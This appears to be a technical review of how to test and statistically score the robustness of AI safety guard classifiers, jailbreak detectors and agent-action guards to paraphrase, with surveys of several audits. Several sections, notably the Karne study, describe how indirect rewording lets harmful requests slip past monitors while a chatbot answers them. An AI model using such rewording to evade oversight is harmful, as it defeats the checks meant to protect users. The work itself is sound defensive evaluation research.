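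Other studies found weaker or mixed effects. Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for quality with human ratings and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers and those of related models too high. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three families and found no significant preference in any of them. A tester can't assume that a judge from the same family as the model it scores will distort the result, or predict in which direction.

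A shared family also does not mean that a model recognises its own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have altered their reasoning and asked them whether anyone had. The models did only slightly better than chance in most tests, and no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. When one step was reworded and the models only had to find it, they succeeded a few per cent of the time. Familiar wording could still influence a verdict even if the model does not recognise the reasoning as its own.

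Repeating the test with a second rewriter is an easy safeguard. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they paraphrased their texts with GPT-4o-mini and with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhou and colleagues chose Claude as their judge because its developer had made none of the five chatbots. They also had Claude decide whether each rewording preserved the intent of the request, and it approved 92% of the back-translations and 82% of the indirect questions. Leaving out the rejected rewordings hardly changed the main result, but a person had checked only Claude's labels for refusals and unsafe answers, not its decisions about intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that models from different companies may miss the same errors. Human readers would still have to check a sample even if every model came from a different developer.

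## How should the results be scored, and how many texts are needed?

A paraphrase test gives two verdicts for each text, which a table with four cells can record. The counts below are invented and cover 200 texts, each with one paraphrase.

| | Flagged after | Not flagged after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged before | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Total | 88 | 112 | 200 |

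Twenty texts lost their flag and eight gained one. Let a be the number of texts flagged both times (80), b the number that lost a flag (20), c the number that gained one (8), d the number flagged neither time (92), and N the total. The main measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags lost | b ÷ (a + b) | 20% |
| Share of unflagged texts that gained a flag | c ÷ (c + d) | 8% |
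| Agreement | (a + d) ÷ N | 86% |
| Change in the overall flag rate | (c − b) ÷ N | −6 percentage points |

A study should report lost and gained flags separately, because a lost flag on a harmful text is a miss and a gained flag on a harmless text is a false alarm. Agreement combines the two and can be high even when the detector fails, if flags are rare. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 texts, then loses all 10 flags and gains none after the rewording, agreement is still 99%.

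For a detector that gives scores, the tester can also calculate the mean score shift, the average of s(T(x)) − s(x), where s(x) is the score of the original and s(T(x)) is the score of its paraphrase. This measure picks up changes too small to change the verdict. But rises and falls cancel out, so the tester also needs the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction. Rare, large changes may still barely affect either average. Pinneri and Louizos had Llama Guard 3 8B score one hand-written refusal as the answer to many different prompts. The refusal's average safety score was 0.962, but for at least one prompt it scored about 0.98 lower than the refusal they used as the original.

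### Do the flips go mostly one way?

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 172 texts whose verdict stayed the same. If rewording had no overall tendency to add or remove flags, each of the 28 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

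z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (20 − 8) ÷ √28 = 2.27

Chance alone would produce a value at least this far from zero about 2.3% of the time (p = 0.023). Pairing the texts makes the difference detectable. A tester who treated the originals and paraphrases as two unrelated groups, with 100 flags in one and 88 in the other, would get p = 0.23.

The formula is an approximation, and an exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious. They calculated that, across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the exact test at the usual 5% level would report one only 2% of the time on average, which makes it likely to miss real differences too. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided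 p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For the invented counts, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.036 and the mid-p test gives 0.024.

The choice between the exact and mid-p tests matters most when few verdicts flip. If five verdicts flip and all five are lost flags, the exact p-value is 0.0625 and the mid-p value is 0.031. The exact test therefore can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six flips, however many texts the study includes.

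Fagerland and colleagues also estimated how many pairs the mid-p test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change. Averaged over their scenarios, it needed 43 pairs for a 25-percentage-point change in the overall rate and about 104 for a 15-point change. They warn against planning a study from these averages, because the required number depends heavily on the underlying rates. Still, a test with a few dozen texts will probably miss a modest change.

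McNemar's test detects a change only if verdicts flip more often in one direction than the other. If 14 texts had lost a flag and 14 had gained one, z would be zero, although 28 verdicts would have depended on the wording. *Say It Another Way* (2025) tested language models on paraphrased questions and reports a similar result. On one benchmark, rewording changed the models' answers in both directions, so a paired t-test showed no significant shift in accuracy.

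### Why "at least one flip" depends on the number of paraphrases

Many studies write several paraphrases of each text. Pinneri and Louizos define the label flip rate as the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. This is a reasonable measure of whether a text has any unstable wording, but it rises with the number of wordings tried. If each paraphrase has an independent probability p of flipping the verdict, the expected label flip rate with k paraphrases is:

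label flip rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, the same detector gets very different scores:

| Paraphrases per text | Label flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

A label flip rate of 40% from ten paraphrases is therefore no worse than one of 14% from three, so readers need to know the number of paraphrases to compare the two rates.

Flips are rarely independent, because some texts are unstable and others are not. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, although it measured chatbots' mistakes instead of label flips. It tested whether language models that were given stored facts about a user brought irrelevant ones into their answers. Each model answered 200 questions three times. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one answer failed.

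| Model | One answer | Two answers | Three answers | Three answers, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 19.6% |

Claude's failures were spread over many questions, so its failure rate rose with the number of answers per question almost as fast as the formula predicts. GPT-4o tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Claude had the lower failure rate with one answer per question, but GPT-4o had the lower rate with three. The difference at three answers could be chance, but the figures show that the number of attempts can affect which system looks better.

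The simplest remedy is to report the average flip rate per paraphrase as well, since this does not rise automatically with the size of the set. A tester who wants to compare label flip rates from sets of different sizes can calculate what a smaller set would have shown. If f of a text's m paraphrases flip the verdict, the probability that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is:

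1 − C(m − f, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k paraphrases from m. For a text with two flips among ten paraphrases, three chosen at random would include at least one flip 53% of the time. Averaging this figure over all the texts gives a label flip rate for sets of three. The same correction helps within a study if a meaning check has rejected more paraphrases of some texts than of others.

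### What can a test with no flips show?

When no verdict flips, the observed survival rate is 100%, but the true rate may be lower. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

Suppose the true survival rate is r. The probability that all n texts keep their verdict is then r^n. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for each end, so its lower limit is the value of r at which r^n = 0.025:

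lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

In the strained-coherence test, the detector kept all eight flags, so the lower limit is 0.025^(1/8) = 0.63. A detector that kept only 63% of its flags would still have a 2.5% chance of keeping eight out of eight. Excluding the two runs that appeared in the judge's prompt leaves six out of six, which lowers the limit to 54%. Pandya and colleagues used the same kind of interval for the failure rate of the ten runs that both their judge and their word counter had flagged, and got 69% to 100%.

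| Texts, with no flips | Lower limit on the survival rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 54% |
| 8 | 63% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 36 | 90% |
| 72 | 95% |
| 368 | 99% |

A tester who wants to support a survival rate of at least 90% therefore needs 36 texts, all of which must keep their verdict. If one flips, the tester needs 54. A lower limit of 95% takes 72 texts with no flips, or 110 with one. Some researchers use a one-sided limit, 0.05^(1/n), which is less strict and gives 69% for eight texts. This is legitimate if they choose it before seeing the results and say so.

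A poor detector could pass a small test by chance. If it lost the flag after one in ten rewordings on average, it would still have a 43% chance (0.9^8) of getting through an eight-text test with no flips.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from having few texts. It assumes the texts are a random sample of the texts that matter, and it can't correct for a faulty paraphrase or an unrepresentative choice of texts.

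### Ten paraphrases of one text are not ten texts

New texts add more information than extra paraphrases of old ones, because paraphrases of the same text tend to keep or lose their flags together. Suppose a detector keeps all its flags on 100 paraphrases, ten for each of ten texts. Treating the paraphrases as independent gives a lower limit of 96% for the share of flags kept. If paraphrases of the same text always behaved alike, the test would contain only ten independent results, and the limit would be 69%. The right figure lies between the two and depends on how similar the verdicts are within each text.

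Pulipaka and colleagues handle this kind of clustering with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data. They draw questions at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the answers to each question together. They recalculate the failure rate, repeat this 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure works for paraphrases if the tester draws original texts and keeps each one's paraphrases with it.

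A bootstrap can't show uncertainty when every result is the same, because every sample it draws is identical. Grok 4 failed on all 200 questions in another part of the study, so the bootstrap interval for its failure rate runs from 100% to 100%. The exact interval would start at 98.2%. A paraphrase test with no flips has the same problem, so it also needs the exact interval. Using the number of texts as n gives a cautious estimate.

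### How many verdicts change without any rewording?

The repeat run missing from the strained-coherence test would have measured the judge's noise floor, which is the rate at which verdicts change without any rewording. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) bases its method on the same idea. Because two outputs from a language model may differ by chance alone, the method samples outputs repeatedly to measure how much they vary when the input stays the same, then compares this with the variation after the input changes.

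The tester runs the detector on each original a second time and counts the changed verdicts. If rewording changes 12 verdicts out of 100 and the repeat run changes four, about eight of the changes are due to the rewording. This estimate is rough, because four out of 100 is compatible with a true noise rate anywhere from 1% to 10%. McNemar's test can check the difference directly by comparing the number of texts on which only the paraphrase changed the verdict with the number on which only the repeat run did.

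The number of repeat runs should match the number of paraphrases. Suppose a judge flags each harmless text 2% of the time at random. A single repeat run would disagree with the first verdict on about 4% of the texts, but at least one of ten repeat runs would disagree on about 20%. Ten paraphrases would also produce disagreements on about 20% by chance, so a tester who compared them with one repeat run would wrongly attribute most of those disagreements to the wording.

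If a guard model or probe always gives the same text the same score, its noise floor is zero, and the tester needs only the neutral paraphrase or another control edit.

### Starting only from flagged texts

A noisy detector flags some borderline texts by luck, and many of these lose their flag on the next run whether or not anyone rewords them. For example, if a detector flags each of 100 clear cases 90% of the time and each of 100 borderline cases 30% of the time, its first run will flag about 90 clear cases and 30 borderline ones. If the tester reruns the detector on only those 120 texts, unchanged, it will flag about 81 of the clear cases and nine of the borderline ones, so a quarter of the flags will disappear.

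A repeat run on the same selected texts measures this effect. Choosing texts by their human labels instead of by the detector's verdicts avoids it.

Selecting only texts that the classifier originally flagged also empties the bottom row of the two-by-two table. Paraphrasing can then remove flags but not add them, which violates the assumption in McNemar's test that changes in either direction are equally likely under the null hypothesis.

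### Fixed thresholds and confidence bands

The tester should set the threshold before scoring the paraphrases. Adjusting it to suit the paraphrases could hide the shift the test is meant to find. An operator usually can't adjust it this way, because original and reworded texts arrive mixed together.

Flip rates reported by detector confidence also need care, because they can change when no verdict does. Pinneri and Louizos calculate separate label flip rates for originals with safety scores up to 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and from 0.75 upward. They also tried temperature scaling, which makes an overconfident detector's scores more moderate by dividing the logarithm of each score's odds by a constant. They prove that this can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't change any verdict at that threshold. Yet the flip rate in ShieldGemma's middle band fell from 50% to 3%, because scaling changed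 which texts were in the band.

The rate fell because the scaling changed which texts were in the band, not because the detector became more stable. With T = 5, the value used for ShieldGemma, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. Many texts on which the detector had been confident, and whose verdicts rarely flipped, moved into the middle band and lowered its flip rate. A report that gives rates by band should therefore also give the overall rate and the number of texts in each band.

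### A change in scores or a change in ranking?

AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, depends only on the order of the scores. A label flips when paraphrasing moves a text's score across the threshold. Either measure can change without the other, as in these invented scores, where the detector flags anything at or above 0.5.

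| Version | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | AUROC | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.00 | – |
| Paraphrase A | 0.75, 0.65, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Paraphrase B | 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |

In paraphrase A, every score falls by 0.15. The ranking is still perfect, but a harmful text and a harmless one both lose their flags. A lower threshold would restore the harmful text's flag. In paraphrase B, no verdict changes, but one harmless text now scores higher than all the harmful ones. No threshold can now separate the two groups, so the detector has lost information.

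Reporting only AUROC would miss the first problem, and reporting only flips would miss the second. Calculating AUROC separately for originals and paraphrases also hides any shift in scores between them, which a tester can find by calculating one AUROC for both versions together. For the originals and paraphrase A, this pooled AUROC is 0.97, because the harmful text whose score fell to 0.45 ranks below the harmless original at 0.55.

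### "No significant change" does not mean "no change"

A small test can fail to find a significant change simply because it is small. To support a claim of stability, the tester should decide in advance how large a change is acceptable, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin.

In the version of the invented example with 14 flips in each direction, the overall flag rate did not change, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −5.2 to +5.2 percentage points. This is slightly wider than a margin of ±5 points, so the result would not establish that the flag rate is stable. A claim about individual verdicts, 14% of which flipped here, needs its own margin, such as an upper limit of 5% on flips beyond the noise floor.

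A group's failure rate can stay the same even when individual results change. Pulipaka and colleagues paraphrased 50 questions from each part of their benchmark, found that failure rates were broadly stable, and concluded that surface wording does not drive the failures. GPT-5.2 failed 52% of one set both before and after paraphrasing. With 26 failures each time, anywhere from none to 48 of the 50 results could have changed.

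On another set, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 68% to 76%, a net change of four questions. If seven questions had become failures and three had stopped being failures, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −4 to +20 percentage points. The change would not be statistically significant, but the interval would still include a large effect. Publishing the two-by-two table for each model would show how many results changed.

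### An audit of jailbreak detectors

Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026 workshop) uses harmless paraphrases to measure false alarms by classifiers that flag attempts to make a chatbot break its safety rules. He treats each verdict as a statistical test of the assumption that a prompt is harmless, so a false alarm is a type I error.

The method compares a prompt's score with the scores of its paraphrases. It assumes exchangeability, which means that if a harmless prompt and its harmless paraphrases are put in order of score, every order is equally likely. The prompt should then have the highest score no more often than any of its paraphrases. The usual way to turn a rank into a p-value is:

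p = (1 + number of paraphrases scoring at least as high as the prompt) ÷ (1 + number of paraphrases)

If a prompt scores higher than all nine of its paraphrases, p = 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. Under exchangeability, flagging only prompts with p ≤ 0.1 limits false alarms to 10%, however the classifier works. With nine paraphrases, the possible p-values are multiples of 0.1, so the limit can't be stricter than 10%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 paraphrases. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the same effect makes a nominal limit of 0.025 an actual limit of 0.02. Ties also matter because a detector may give many texts the same score. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which uses a similar p-value to check whether an online service is running the model it claims to run, breaks ties at random.

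Punjabi started from 150 harmless prompts, called anchors, from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. The five classifiers were Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, they flagged between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases, depending on the classifier. These are false positive rates, not label flip rates, because a classifier can wrongly flag every paraphrase of an anchor without changing its label. They also aren't error rates for ordinary traffic, because both sources collect harmless prompts that look dangerous.

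The ranks are more informative about wording. If the scores were exchangeable, the p-values would be spread evenly over the grid. The largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across classifiers, and every classifier's 95% interval excluded zero. The anchors therefore scored systematically differently from their paraphrases. The classifiers may have reacted to wording that has nothing to do with harm, but the paraphraser may also have softened the prompts, for instance by replacing alarming words. In that case, exchangeability would fail because of how the paraphrases were made.

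Punjabi then replaced the default thresholds with a separate threshold for each prompt, based on its paraphrases. False alarms fell to between 11% and 23%, but the classifiers also caught far fewer attacks. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, detection rates fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected 10% to 14% of the requests, close to what Punjabi calls the structural floor, and Llama Guard 4 detected 42%.

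Comparing a prompt with its own paraphrases could produce such a floor. Faithful paraphrases of a harmful request are just as harmful, so a detector that responded only to content would give the request and its paraphrases the same score. It would then flag the request only at the permitted false alarm rate, as it would a harmless prompt. A detector that stays well above the floor may be reacting to the original wording of known attacks, and in that case its higher detection rate would not make it the better detector.

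## Do guard classifiers keep their verdicts when only the wording changes?

Guard classifiers keep most of their verdicts when someone rewords ordinary text, largely because most ordinary text is harmless and stays unflagged. Rewording changes the verdict much more often when the guard flagged the original text. Some of these lost flags are errors by the guard, but others disappear because the rewrite softened the text.

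### Six open guard models

Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma on a small language model's answers and the same model's paraphrases of them. For the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, the label flip rate was 50% for original answers it had confidently rated unsafe (safety scores up to 0.25), 83.3% for those with scores between 0.25 and 0.75, and only 0.25% for those it had confidently rated safe.

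The two high rates probably come from very few texts. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the number of originals in each band, but their percentages limit what it could be. When they divide the originals at a threshold of 0.5 instead, 59.09% of Llama Guard 3 8B's unsafe originals flip. The smallest counts that produce this percentage are 13 out of 22, and if there were 22 unsafe originals, at most 18 were in the confidently unsafe band. The true counts could be two or more times as large. The third column below gives the smallest counts that fit each guard's published percentages.

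| Guard | Flip rate, originals rated unsafe | Smallest numbers that fit | Flip rate, originals rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% | 31 of 39 | 1.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% | 13 of 22 | 0.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% | 29 of 43 | 4.3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% | 47 of 59 | 1.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 28 of 44 | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 19 of 32 | 1.1% |

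The 95% interval for 13 flips out of 22 runs from 36% to 79%, so the differences between guards mean little. The difference between unsafe and safe originals appears in all six guards and is much too large to be chance.

Far more of the originals were safe. Granite Guardian 8B flipped on 0.06% of the originals it had confidently rated safe, a rate that requires at least 1,539 of them. If all six guards scored the same texts, Llama Guard 3 8B's overall flip rate was probably between 1% and 3%. Pinneri and Louizos report an average of 44.5% for this guard, but they weighted the three confidence bands equally even though nearly all the texts were in one band.

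The high flip rate for unsafe originals is also hard to interpret as an error rate. The originals had no human labels, so a change from unsafe to safe may have corrected a false alarm. Because the guards rated so few answers unsafe, some of those answers may have had unusually low scores that almost any rewrite would have moved closer to the typical score.

### Commercial moderation services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four commercial classifiers. They used four sets of online comments that mention gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and a fifth set of 1,147 comments from political forums on Reddit. They reworded the comments in two ways: by translating one sentence of each into German and back, and by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the whole comment. The table shows the change in the share of comments flagged, from the least affected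 set to the most affected.

| Classifier | Back-translation of one sentence | Rewrite by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 5 to 6 points | 20 to 32 points |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 3 to 6 points | 9 to 17 points |
| Perspective | 1 to 3 points | 7 to 14 points |
| Clarifai | 2 to 3 points | 5 to 13 points |

This measure compares only the totals before and after, so the share of individual verdicts that changed may be higher. On the Reddit comments, OpenAI's classifier kept only 35% of its flags after the GPT-3.5 rewrite.

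However, the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the comment but didn't ask it to preserve the meaning. Achara and Chhabra read 300 rewritten versions of harmful comments and judged that 35 had become harmless, including 16 of the 100 from Reddit. A classifier should not flag these. If the Reddit comments they read were typical, rewrites that became harmless account for at most about a quarter of the flags that OpenAI's classifier dropped on Reddit comments.

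Other comments became milder without becoming harmless. In the published examples, "slob" becomes "unkempt", and "nasty woman" becomes "fierce woman", which is closer to praise. Perspective also has separate scores for insults and profanity, so a swear word is part of what it is meant to detect, not a surface cue. Labelling each rewrite harmful or harmless cannot show how much the score should have dropped. The audit therefore shows that this kind of rewriting changed verdicts, but not how many of the changes were mistakes. It also used an older OpenAI model, text-moderation-007, so the figures may not apply to later ones.

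### Harmful requests at three levels of explicitness

Karne varied only the explicitness of the wording, meaning how directly a request states its aim. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, kept each original, and had Claude write two more versions so that every request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt form. Only 14 originals were indirect, so Claude wrote nearly all of the indirect versions.

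Two Claude models then checked that the versions asked for the same thing and differed in explicitness. The same model family wrote and judged the versions, which is a weakness, but two people also read 100 sets of three versions. One found that the request stayed the same in 97 sets, and the other found that it did in all 100. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets, respectively. They often reversed the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so the comparison between the indirect version and the other two is the most reliable.

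Karne set every monitor's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate and kept it fixed for all three versions. Karne sent each version to the chatbot model Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The two probes and Latent Guard in the table use Gemma's activations. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

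| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, where Gemma refused | Indirect requests flagged, where Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% |
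| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% |

All seven monitors flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Llama Guard 3 gave different verdicts to the indirect and blunt versions of at least 79% of the requests. Length probably doesn't explain this, because the direct versions were the shortest, but their flag rates were always between those of the indirect and blunt versions.

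The model gpt-oss-safeguard appears to be the steadiest, but its scores cluster so close to 1 that numerical noise changed 17% to 25% of its verdicts from one run to the next. Karne therefore used the majority verdict from three runs. The rise from 59% to 76% is probably real, since there is no obvious reason for noise to favour blunt requests. However, a single changed verdict from this guard is weak evidence that the wording caused the change.

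The last two columns matter because a monitor adds little protection when the chatbot would refuse anyway. Every monitor caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Of these, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153, Llama Guard 3 missed 321, and the three monitors that use Gemma's activations missed between 259 and 270. Combining monitors hardly helped. Karne tested pairs that flagged a request if either monitor flagged it, and at a combined false positive rate of 1%, no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

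Gemma's activations may explain why the probes did no better. Karne measured how closely each request's activations resembled those of harmful prompts. For the 344 requests, this similarity was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer version than in the blunt one, with the standard deviation calculated over harmless prompts. A probe that relies on this similarity will tend to miss the requests that Gemma answers.

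The answered and refused groups contain different requests, so comparing them is not a paraphrase test. Karne checked whether subject matter explained the gap and found that the gap, averaged over the four text guards, appeared in all eight categories of harm. But some indirect versions may be vaguer than others. Gemma would be more likely to answer the vague ones, and the guards would be more likely to miss them. The gap could therefore reflect the guards' dependence on wording, a real difference in how much the requests reveal, or both.

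### Is an indirect request simply a milder one?

A guard should be less ready to flag a softened request if softening also makes the request less harmful. To test whether it does, Karne had two automated graders judge Gemma's answers against the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when softened (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also read 200 answers and judged whether each gave usable help with the original request. One found that all 198 answers they labelled did, and the other found that 194 of the 200 did.

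Most of these indirect requests led Gemma to provide what the original request had asked for, which is strong evidence that they were dangerous to let through. An operator trying to prevent harmful answers would have wanted the classifier to flag them.

The result does not show that the indirect requests contained as much evidence of harm as the blunt ones. A request can have both an innocent and a harmful reading, and one answer can serve both. A guard that reads only the request has to decide which reading is more likely without seeing an answer. Karne's annotators compared the versions with each other and the answers with the original request, but they did not judge the indirect requests alone under the guards' policies. Such judgments, from readers who also saw harmless requests in the same indirect style, would show how many requests a careful reader would flag.

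The blunt versions can also contain extra information. Karne's instructions were to state the harmful aim as plainly as possible, including the intent behind it, and stated malicious intent justifies a more confident verdict. But this explains little of Llama Guard 3's behaviour. Of the 79-point difference between its flag rates for the indirect and blunt versions, 62 points arose between the indirect and direct versions, and the instructions for the direct versions ruled out stating malicious intent.

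### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

Any rewrite leaves room for argument about whether the content changed. Karne avoided this problem with steering, which alters a model's activations while it processes unchanged text. The experiment used Qwen3Guard and had three steps:

1. For half of the requests, Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's activations for the blunt version and for the indirect version. This gives a direction in the guard's activations that corresponds to greater explicitness.
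2. Karne took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered, and added a shift in that direction as Qwen3Guard processed them.
3. Karne repeated this with shifts of different sizes and with other directions as controls.

At each of eight layers, the altered activation is:

h′ = h + α × s × e

h is the original activation, e is the direction, s is the average size of the difference between the indirect and blunt versions of a request, and α is the strength of the shift. When α = 1, the shift has size s. The table shows the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

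| Strength (α) | Explicitness direction | Same direction, harm component removed | Explicitness direction from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random directions hardly changed the flag rate, so a disturbance of that size does not explain the effect. As a harmless-text control, Karne rewrote 450 harmless prompts at the same three levels and calculated the direction from those alone. This direction worked almost as well, which is good evidence that Qwen3Guard treats blunt phrasing as a sign of danger.

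Karne also estimated a harm direction from the guard's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then removed the shift's component along that direction. About half of the effect remained at the two lower strengths, and more remained at full strength. Karne says the experiment is consistent with the other findings but doesn't prove them, because it covers only one guard and one type of intervention, and other parts of the activations may contain information about harm.

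The harmless-text direction also raised the guard's harm reading about as much as the main direction did, so explicitness and harm overlap in Qwen3Guard's activations. Karne also steered only harmful requests, so the shift might have strengthened evidence of harm that the guard had already found. Applying the same shift to harmless requests would show whether apparent bluntness alone can trigger a flag.

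### Guards that check an agent's actions

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards of this kind on 1,220 labelled actions. They reworded the user's request in six ways, including a human paraphrase and a version with typing errors, and used a control that changed only the spacing. Rewording changed each general-purpose model's verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the control did. For four guards built specifically for agents, the average difference was between 1.3 and 3.5 points.

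These low rates are limited evidence that guards are robust to rewording, because the study reworded only the user's request, not the action being judged. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard in the study, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, even when it did not see the request. Its stability therefore shows only that it did not need the request for this test, in which the attacks come from material the agent reads while working.

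Translating the request had a larger effect. For the nine smallest guards, the average excess over the control ranged from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 points for Amharic. In some cases, the effect was much larger than the average. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated one instruction into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of that task's actions to blocking 92%.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) changed the form of the action itself in *ToolRosetta*. The original actions name a tool and list its inputs in JSON, a common data format. The researchers used code to turn each action into a Python call or a shell command, then converted it back and confirmed that the tool and inputs were identical. This conversion check rules out altered content more firmly than any check on a natural-language paraphrase. The table gives approximate false positive rates for some of the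 guards on one benchmark.

| Guard | Original form | Shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | 63% |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 93% |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 67% |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 29% |
| StepGuard | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole plans or records instead of single actions, and they performed poorly even on the original form. TS-Guard, the clearer case, also caught 6.6 points more of the unsafe actions in shell form, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe actions) fell from 0.90 to 0.83. It had become more cautious and also worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

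TS-Guard's training data contained actions only in JSON, so the shell form was unfamiliar. But this cannot fully explain the result, because StepGuard's training data also used JSON and its verdicts barely changed. TS-Guard may also have treated shell access as a risk in itself, since a shell can do much more than a hotel-booking tool. The control for the extra tool cannot rule this out, because it added the shell tool's definition to the tool list but left the action in its original form.

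### What can a changed verdict mean?

Pinneri and Louizos open with a guard that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. From this one pair, we can't tell whether the guard reacted to the word "unsafe", to the hint that the user had said something unsafe, or to something else.

A detector may be right to change its verdict when a paraphrase alters the content. In another of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, Llama Guard 3 8B gave a score of 0.26 to a statement that people with mental disabilities should be shut away from society. It gave 0.87 to a paraphrase that recommended separating them "for their own protection". The recommendation may still be harmful, but the paraphrase added a justification, so the pair is not a fair test of wording.

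A verdict may change because a score near the threshold dropped modestly or because the classifier became much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Karne's results include both cases. Raising the permitted false positive rate from 1% to 10% reduced WildGuard's misses among the 344 softened requests from 177 to 39, but Llama Guard 3's only from 321 to 272. WildGuard still scored most of these requests above 90% of harmless prompts, whereas Llama Guard 3 had largely stopped distinguishing them from harmless text. The AUROCs on all the indirect requests, 0.96 for WildGuard and 0.70 for Llama Guard 3, fit this explanation.

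The number of missed requests also depends on the sample used to set the threshold. When Karne set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using prompts from a different chat collection, Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 requests instead of 245. The guard and the requests were the same, so a count of changed verdicts is hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

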